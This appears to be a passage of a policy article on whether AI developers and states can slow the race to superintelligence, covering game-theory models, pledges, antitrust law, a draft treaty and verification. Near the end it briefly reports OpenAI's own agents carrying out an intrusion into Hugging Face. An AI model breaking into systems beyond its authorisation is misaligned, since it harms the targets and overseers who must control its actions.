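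Pauses in virus research were harder to end. In January 2012, scientists who had made bird flu spread between ferrets agreed with colleagues to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. Researchers complained that this blocked useful work, including the search for animals in which to test MERS treatments, and officials exempted several projects. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, once it had a procedure for reviewing each proposal, but Trump ordered another in May 2025.

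Genome editing provides better evidence that temporary limits can persist. Since late 2015, Congress has barred American regulators from considering any trial that would use edited embryos to start a pregnancy. The rule is part of an annual spending law, so it expires unless Congress renews it. Many other countries have outright bans. Demand for change is weak, since most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have doctors test their embryos and choose a healthy one. The limits did not stop the Chinese researcher He Jiankui, whose edited embryos led to the birth of three children. A Chinese court sent him to prison in 2019, but the children's edits are permanent.

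The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for a permanent ban, because it was written to last indefinitely. It has been in force for half a century, but it has no inspectors, and the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded its secret weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president admitted the truth only in 1992. The United States had given up its own biological weapons before the treaty, partly because it had nuclear weapons, so a Soviet breach did not force it to restart.

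Neither of the two research pauses became permanent, although both virus pauses lasted longer than many researchers wanted. The pauses ended once there was a way to approve individual experiments. Barnett's example of above-ground nuclear tests is not a clear case of a temporary limit becoming permanent either. The moratorium that began in 1958 collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the lasting ban came from a separate treaty in 1963.

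The restrictions that lasted longest covered things that few powerful people badly wanted. Superintelligence is different, since companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on advanced AI and Trump says that whoever wins superintelligence wins. When the Soviet Union violated the weapons ban, the United States still had its nuclear deterrent, but a country that kept to a ban on superintelligence might have no adequate defence against one that broke it. Lawmakers can write a permanent ban into law, but its survival would depend on whether the companies and states most able to build superintelligence trusted each other not to build it.

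## Why developers find it hard to slow down together

Companies could slow AI development without a ban if each trusted the others to do the same. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for this, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within hours, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. But a company can want everyone to slow down and still have good reason to continue at full speed itself. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain when this happens.

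### A game between two companies

Imagine two equally strong companies that must each decide whether to race or to pace. If both pace, they share the market and earn 50 each. If only one races, it earns 80 and the other earns 20. If both race, they share the market again and earn 50 each. However, if either company races, there is some risk of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Multiplying the earnings by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives these averages:

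| What the companies do | If racing carries a 10 percent risk | If racing carries a 50 percent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 50 each | 50 each |
| One races | 72 for the racer, 18 for the other | 40 for the racer, 10 for the other |
| Both race | 45 each | 25 each |

When the risk is 10 percent, a company whose rival paces earns 72 by racing and 50 by pacing. If the rival races, the company earns 45 by racing and 18 by pacing. Each company therefore races whatever the other does, and both earn 45 when they could have earned 50 by pacing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promising to pace does not help because each company would gain by breaking its promise.

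When the risk is 50 percent, a company whose rival paces earns 50 by pacing and only 40 by racing, so neither has a reason to break a mutual promise to pace. But if the rival races, the company earns 25 by racing and only 10 by pacing. This is an assurance game, in which pacing together and racing together are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. With these payoffs, a company should pace only if it is more than 60 percent confident that its rival will.

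The game changes when racing against a restrained rival earns exactly as much as pacing:

80 × (1 − p) = 50

So p, the risk from racing, is 37.5 percent. Just above that level, at 40 percent, restraint would require each company to be more than 90 percent confident that the other would also hold back.

If racing alone were worth 60 instead of 80, the threshold would fall to a risk of about 17 percent. A compulsory waiting period might make racing alone less valuable, because a company that got ahead would have to wait before using its new model to get further ahead.

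Each company acts on its own estimate of the risk. If one company puts it at 50 percent and its rival puts it at 10 percent, the rival will race regardless, and the worried company, expecting this, will race too. One optimistic developer can therefore be enough to keep the others from slowing down.

### Racing to the precipice

Companies can also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

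A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Here e measures enmity, from 0, where the teams don't mind who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But when it wins, a disaster is more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n on average. The gain and the cost are equal when:

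s = µ/(en)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give the following risks when µ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0 percent | 19 percent | 23 percent |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
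| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20 percent | 44 percent | 45 percent |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |

In all these cases, disaster is more likely with five teams than with two. More enmity also raises the risk, except when there are only two teams and neither knows its own or the other's capability. Those teams take full precautions at either level of enmity. But if skill matters more than it does in these cases, extra teams can slightly reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals.

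More surprisingly, knowing teams' capabilities raises the risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. If enmity is 1 and the team leads by 0.3, its safety level is 0.3 and it has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster. Teams without this knowledge cannot adjust their precautions to how close a rival is. Total ignorance is always safest in the model, although public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if enmity is low and skill matters little.

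This model predicts few precautions when a race is close, and American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the teams in the model choose a safety level once and cannot react to each other or agree to slow down. The model is therefore more useful for predicting what happens without an agreement than whether an agreement would last.

### When self-interest is enough

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can react to each other. At every moment, each chooses a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing), and its capability is its total progress so far. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between zero and one. While the more capable company is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

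A company's profit grows at a rate α with its own progress and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. In the simplest version, the hazard λ (the rate at which disasters occur) is the same however far capabilities are ahead of safety. If both companies start level with safety research, there are three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting restraint is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both stable.
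- If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable, but racing regardless of the danger is not.

When two companies race, they advance faster than safety research by 1 − g, and their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both kept pace with safety research. The extra profit is worth the risk if the hazard is lower than this. A company that slows down while its rival races gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress still reduces its profit. If the rival never slows down, the company will do so only if the hazard exceeds this larger loss.

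In an invented example, α is 40 percent a year, β is 30 percent, and safety research moves at half of racing speed. The companies race if the hazard is below 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 percent a year. Between 5 and 20 percent, they may race or hold back. If safety research moved at 80 percent of racing speed, these limits would fall to 2 and 8 percent. Faster safety research therefore makes the world safer directly and also makes restraint easier to sustain, because companies gain less by moving faster than it does.

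This result is encouraging because it shows that profit-seeking companies could slow down without a government. They don't need to care about anyone else, because the model counts only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the companies also counted the harm to society.

But restraint can break down. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety research, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. In the middle case, if a company slows down and its rival does not respond, the company gains only a brief period of safety and loses its lead. Companies that discount future profits more heavily can also be more inclined to race, because they care less about dangers that grow over time.

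Hidden progress also makes restraint harder. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a company can race for months before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay before each company's progress becomes visible. In the example above, with profits discounted at 15 percent a year and a hazard of 6 percent, restraint is possible in their model only if the delay is at most about eight months. At a hazard of 5.5 percent, the limit is about four months. OpenAI kept GPT-4 in-house for six months, which is between these two limits.

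This seems to contradict the 2013 result that information makes races more dangerous. Unlike those in the 2013 model, the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond when a rival speeds up, so visible progress discourages cheating. An inspector could therefore usefully reveal whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace without revealing exactly how close its rivals are.

Real companies would find restraint harder than in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because the model has only two companies, no newcomers, and a risk that both companies understand. One strategy that sustains restraint in the model is to threaten to race forever after any violation. This works if everyone sees violations correctly, but a single false alarm could end the arrangement.

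### What companies promised and what they did

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This fits the payoff table, in which a company that slows down alone does worst.

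A conditional promise can still be useful in an assurance game, where each company wants to slow down if the others do. But someone has to move first or bring the companies together. An earlier Anthropic pledge applied only if every rival slowed down too, and Tech Trenches called it a pledge "that never has to be kept". That criticism is fair if there is always one company that refuses.

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked for the US government's help. The signatures show that many employees understand the problem, but they cannot commit their employers to anything.

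*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models still in training. There is a precedent in banking, where some banks have government supervisors who work alongside their staff. Anthropic committed to providing this access without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

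Evaluators could shorten the delay before rivals learn about hidden progress, an advantage Fudenberg and Koh mention. But evaluators would need to see models in training and report quickly enough for others to respond. The limits on access that Mowshowitz criticises may be a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, but they make it easier for developers to race undetected.

Musk also endorsed Amodei's essay, but added that research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding models while research continues could make a joint slowdown harder, because it widens the gap between what a company has and what its rivals can see.

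On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. None of those measures limits how fast a company may develop AI, and the accord cannot be legally enforced. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed it but argued that even one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

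Developers kept releasing models after these promises. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to the partisan site Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay. Meta had released an open-weight model in August, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat reported that he also said Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns.

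These releases do not prove that anyone broke a promise, because companies can finish and sell existing models while slowing work on the next ones, and the promises on evaluators do not limit how fast companies develop models. But a rival would see little sign of restraint and so have little reason to slow down itself. By the end of November, companies had agreed on some ways to check each other's safety practices, but they had not publicly agreed on how much any of them would slow down.

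### The race to the top

Anthropic builds frontier models because it thinks a careful company can improve the whole industry. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice, the practice attracts good recruits, customers or favourable publicity, and rivals copy it to compete.

Amodei says that when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. His evidence is mostly his own experience, and Mowshowitz points out that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic.

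OpenAI's quick promise on evaluators is a better example because it is public. But an evaluator barely slows a company down. A pledge to pause would slow it much more, and competition led Anthropic to weaken its own rule on pausing. So the race to the top plausibly spreads precautions like evaluators, but there is little evidence that it can get companies to slow down together.

Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field", though it gives a company more influence over others' safety practices. He also accepts that a company can have some of this influence without leading. That weakens the case for being first, unless the leader's extra influence outweighs the harm of speeding up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running two races, one towards better safety and one towards superintelligence, and that the safety standard it is aiming for is still far from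 sufficient.

The 2013 model gives a rough sense of how much influence a careful company needs. If µ is 2, enmity is 1 and no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, adding a fifth team that behaves like the other four raises the risk from 50 to 60 percent. Such a company would have to make its rivals substantially more careful, or less hostile to each other, just to undo the effect of joining. Amodei is confident that Anthropic has done more than this, but nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without it.

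A slowdown can set an example only if others can see it. Since Anthropic's postponement is private, its rivals may suspect that the training run would have been late anyway. If evaluators confirmed the plans and the work under way, the delay would give rivals a much better reason to follow.

Other critics think Amodei's proposals would protect the companies already in front. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that regulation would let developers who can afford "armies of lawyers" write the rules and keep others out. The French developer Mistral says some established companies want regulation "designed to favour them over competitors", according to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*. Karpf (2026) adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed a slowdown.

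The danger of entrenching the leading companies depends on the rule. Rules that apply only to frontier developers leave small companies alone until they approach the frontier, where the cost of audits and legal advice could deter them. If everyone slows down by the same proportion, the leader stays ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of restraint, by contrast, the leader slows down to let its rival catch up, and then they continue together. A company that proposed this while it was ahead would be giving up its lead, so its rivals would have more reason to believe it. Governments can reduce the danger of entrenchment by writing the rules themselves, although Le Pogam worries about who would control the regulator.

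### What competition law allows

Companies that agree to slow down may also be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal without weighing their benefits. Courts judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm.

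A court could see an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output. If it found that restricting output was the agreement's only purpose, it would be unlikely to accept the companies' concern for safety as a defence. In a 1978 case, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the Supreme Court rejected this argument.

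Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would make their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that each company may decide to slow down by itself, but object to the companies making that decision together. Their evidence includes the public replies to Amodei's essay and the employees' July statement. This evidence seems thin, since the plaintiffs have to show an actual agreement, and endorsing an essay is not the same as promising its author to do what it proposes. A written agreement to limit training compute or postpone releases would carry much more legal risk.

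Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. But Altman said OpenAI did not need one to begin its safety work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

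Some cooperation is much safer legally. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 government statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Developers could probably share warnings about dangerous model behaviour on similar grounds. They could also fund safety research together, as long as each set its own development schedule. But the statement was about cyber threats, so it gives little protection to an agreement on the pace of development.

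The uncertainty grew in December 2024, when the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. It had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, and the head of its antitrust division has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance of this kind.

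Competition law therefore leaves a lot of room for safety work but little for a private agreement to slow down. It does not prevent a company from slowing down alone or inviting evaluators in, the steps Anthropic has taken so far. Legislation would be a more secure basis for a joint slowdown, because companies can obey the same law without making an agreement with each other. If inspectors could detect violations and the penalties exceeded the gains from racing, a company would have less need to trust its rivals. An American law could give American developers this assurance about each other, but not about developers in China.

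## What an agreement between states would need

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that whether a government keeps racing to build superintelligence depends on how bad it thinks losing control of it would be. They work out how bad that has to be before a purely self-interested state prefers a moratorium. They are responding to critics of a moratorium, who argue that the American and Chinese governments will both keep racing because each would rather share the danger than fall behind.

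### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Their model has a frontrunner and a laggard, and each decides once whether to race or pause. The result depends mainly on four quantities:

- The capability gap is how far the frontrunner is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 (it doesn't matter who builds superintelligence first) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence.
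- The cost of losing control, C, falls on both states, whichever of them causes the catastrophe.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C. A state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, a figure taken loosely from surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses never causes one but is less likely to beat a rival that races.

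If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when:

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

Here s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), q is the chance that the state would lose if both behaved alike, and B is the advantage from racing, which equals (1 − s)/σ. If its rival races, a state still does best to pause when:

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

For two equally capable states, these formulas give the following thresholds:

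| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | C at which a mutual pause becomes stable | C at which pausing is best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

When W is 1, losing safely is worth 0, so C is the distance from defeat down to catastrophe divided by the distance from defeat up to victory. In the top row, a mutual pause is stable if C is at least 1.6, which is a modest requirement for a government that takes extinction seriously. But until C reaches 8.9, mutual racing is stable too, as in the assurance game between companies, so each state needs good evidence that the other has paused.

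A clear lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time if both behaved alike, with W and σ as in the top row. The frontrunner then pauses once C reaches about 1.4, even if its rival races, but the laggard joins the pause only when C is above about 3.6. Between those values, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

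The word "moratorium" is slightly misleading, because in the model one of the states still builds superintelligence after a mutual pause, and always does so safely. The result supports a delay that solves the safety problem, but has little bearing on a permanent ban. A pause that left some of the danger in place would be less attractive than the table implies. Governments may also think that racing is safer than Roussel and colleagues assume. If governments put the risk at 5 percent, the 1.6 in the top row rises to 2.9.

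Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried. Their evidence includes the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments have set up since. However, a government can sign a declaration without giving up much. A government that considered C high enough to justify a moratorium would presumably have begun to discuss its terms.

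### A draft treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, have written such terms in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they think someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that nearly every other state joins.

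The draft has two main limits on training compute:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve |
| Below 10^22 | Allowed without approval |

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders bill and a third of the computation the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. People could keep using existing models, but could not use more than 10^23 operations to train them further. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody can predict what a larger model will be able to do, and because better methods would produce more capable models within the same limits.

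To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft measures computing power in H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Anyone with more than 16 of them, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them at a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. They would also track new chips from the factory onwards and count a broken chip as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

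Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, or rerun some of the work the owner had declared. They could also require slow connections between chips, which permit inference but not large-scale training, because training moves far more data between them. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

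The draft also restricts research, since models can improve without more chips. The restrictions cover research on better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Medical diagnosis, drug discovery, robotics and other specific applications would stay legal.

A government that suspects cheating can demand an explanation, which the accused state must give within five days. It can also request a surprise inspection, with access within 24 hours. But an inspection needs the consent of the coalition's executive council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, and each has a veto. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, leaving the other to rely on its intelligence agencies to detect cheating.

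Members could use force as a last resort, after sanctions and other pressure, or immediately in an emergency. Any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb the site. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and say what would make it stop, and the other members would agree in advance not to retaliate. A nuclear power seems very unlikely to keep that promise while another member is bombing its data centres. A state could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large chip clusters, and members could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence.

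Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over several years and a consensus that their methods work. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models, and a single project, monitored by all, would carry out further development. Scher and colleagues expect this could take decades. The draft treaty's amendment rules require both the United States and China to agree to relax the limits, so either could prolong the halt for its own reasons. The draft leaves the conditions for later, but negotiators could reduce that danger by writing them into the treaty.

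### Why chips are easier to inspect than ideas

Specialised chips are unusually easy to track during manufacture. Nvidia designs most of them, one Taiwanese company makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company makes the machines needed to print them. Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty alongside China, but it already accepts international nuclear inspections through a special arrangement, and Scher and colleagues propose the same kind of arrangement for chips.

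Chips that owners already have are harder to find, especially when few are in one place. A site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably also find a site with 10,000, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

By their figures, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The worry is that a hidden cluster of 1,000 would therefore reach the prohibited level of 10^24 in about 12 days. One such run might not be dangerous with today's methods, since many existing models were trained with more computation. But a government could repeat or extend it for months, and a treaty would not rule this out if only the largest sites could be reliably found.

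Research on algorithms is even harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that needed fewer than eight H100s. The draft treaty lets anyone own 16 without inspection, so a small team could do a good deal of forbidden research on legal hardware.

Scher and colleagues estimate that training has historically become three times as efficient each year. If secret research continued at that rate, then after just over two years a training run at the legal limit would achieve what had once taken ten times as much computing. Inspectors could miss this progress even if they counted every chip correctly.

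A secret team would eventually want to use a large cluster, because many methods that look promising in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations help much more in large training runs. If inspectors review the code for every large run and find an undeclared method, someone has probably broken the rules. Such reviews would not help against a government with its own large hidden cluster, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

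Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on research, and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best means of finding secret projects. At most tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could interview many of them and offer asylum to those who report violations. The American financial regulator already pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. For known AI companies, he favours software that reads their code and alerts a human inspector only when it finds something suspicious.

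Most people obey the law, and Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would reduce the effort devoted to it to 1 to 10 percent of its former level, though he calls this speculative. Even 1 percent might be enough to undermine the ban if it were all in one well-funded government programme.

An agreement becomes harder to verify as AI systems take over more of the research. If copies of a model replace the scientists on a project, there may be no potential whistleblowers left. The project would need only chips and a capable model, and a spy can copy a model much more easily than recruit a research team. Governments that wait for clearer evidence of danger may therefore be too late to verify the agreement they want. However, Scher warns that a repressive government could abuse the power to watch scientists, read their code and restrict what they publish. That risk is a reason to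 restrict as little research as possible.

### How the time to respond shrinks

States would also need to detect cheating early enough to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a leader and a follower that agree to pause for 36 months. The follower is six months behind and makes most of its progress by copying the leader. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, copying becomes less useful as the gap closes, so the follower takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader has those 12 months to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

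During the pause, however, both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. If the follower complies for a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months to catch up. After two years of compliance, it needs 5.7 months. By then the models are still as far apart as when the pause began, but the leader has less than half as long to respond. The overhang therefore weakens the pause while it is still in force, though the usual worry about an overhang is what happens when a pause ends.

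A shorter warning time requires more monitoring, and each country will pay only so much for it. In Gan's example, the outcomes have these values for either country:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| It cheats and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both comply | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival races | 0.6 |

A state that cheats and is caught in time ends up in a race worth 1.0. Complying is at least as good as cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. If monitoring uncovers cheating at an average rate of m times a month, and the warning time is w months, that chance is 1 − e^(−mw), so m must be at least 0.383/w.

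Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, in the same units. Complying is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a loss of more than 1.5 from monitoring. Since m is 0.383/w, where w is the warning time in months, the agreement can last only if 27 × 0.383/w is at most 1.5. The warning time must therefore be at least 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Warning time in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of complying after that cost |
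|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, the warning time has fallen to 6.9 months. From then on, each country would rather race than pay for the monitoring needed to keep the other from cheating.

Gan considers two ways to make the agreement last longer. In the first, the treaty also commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify it. This makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, and the agreement lasts 25.5 months. In the second, monitoring costs half as much, and the agreement lasts 31.8 months without any matched safety research. The paper's abstract can be misread as giving 31.8 months for both measures together.

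Combining the two measures would not move that date, because the planned end of the pause sets it. After month 31.8, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up, so the model no longer applies. The date is not a prediction that the agreement would fail then.

The exact numbers deserve little confidence, because Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring for illustration. Small changes to the example can matter a great deal:

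| Change to the example | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| The leader needs two months to restart after discovering a cheat | 10.9 months |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 months |
| The leader expects 55 percent of the control after a race, instead of half | 10.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It never starts |

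Two other assumptions are just as important. First, Gan treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive defeat, but in the same example, a leader that ignored the cheating and restarted on schedule would still be first to build AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. That makes cheating much less valuable, unless the follower could use a temporary lead to do lasting damage. Second, the values in the game imply milder risks than the model of AI development that supplies the warning times, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. With risks that high, the leader would at first rather tolerate cheating than restart the race, so its threat to restart would not deter the follower. An agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research had made a race more survivable.

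The minimum level of monitoring makes cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. This would be poor protection for a government that feared its rival might cheat even without expecting to gain from it. To reduce the success rate to 10 percent at the start of the pause, the countries would need six times as much monitoring, at a cost of about 5.2, which is more than the 1.5 they gain from cooperating.

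The advice to watch chips as well as models still holds. Scher and colleagues' draft lets the council cap annual chip production, and in Gan's model the warning time stays constant if computing power stops growing. A cap would give up some benefits of existing AI, which also needs chips. Without one, states would have to accept that the warning time shrinks every month, or keep improving their monitoring. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China, and over such a long period it would be reckless to set the level of inspection once and never change it.

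### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way for states to restrain each other without a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable its AI project. They might begin with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would have much reason to try.

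Sabotage is attractive because rivals need not trust each other or agree on anything. Large data centres are also fragile and hard to hide. In Gan's model, a country that discovers cheating can only restart its own programme. If it could use sabotage to stop the rival's programme within days, it would need much less warning.

But deterrence works best when everyone knows what will provoke an attack. An AI project improves gradually, with no event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion, and a data centre training next year's chatbot looks much like one training a superintelligence. A state might strike a harmless project or wait too long. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance. A published limit on training compute would help, but rivals would need to agree on the limit and verify it, which is most of what a treaty would require.

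An attack could also start a war. Scher and colleagues cite two precedents for stopping a dangerous programme by force: the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China do.

Accidents make this worse. OpenAI needed four days to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents. If the agents had broken into a Chinese data centre, the Chinese government could reasonably have taken it for American sabotage, and for those four days nobody in the US government could have corrected the mistake.

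States can only sabotage projects they know about. The threat of sabotage gives them a reason to bury, spread out or hide their data centres, which would also make a later treaty harder to verify. Sabotage therefore makes more sense as a last resort within an agreement, where inspections reveal more and the limits are public, than as a replacement for one. Even then, it carries a risk of war that the treaty cannot remove.

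### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

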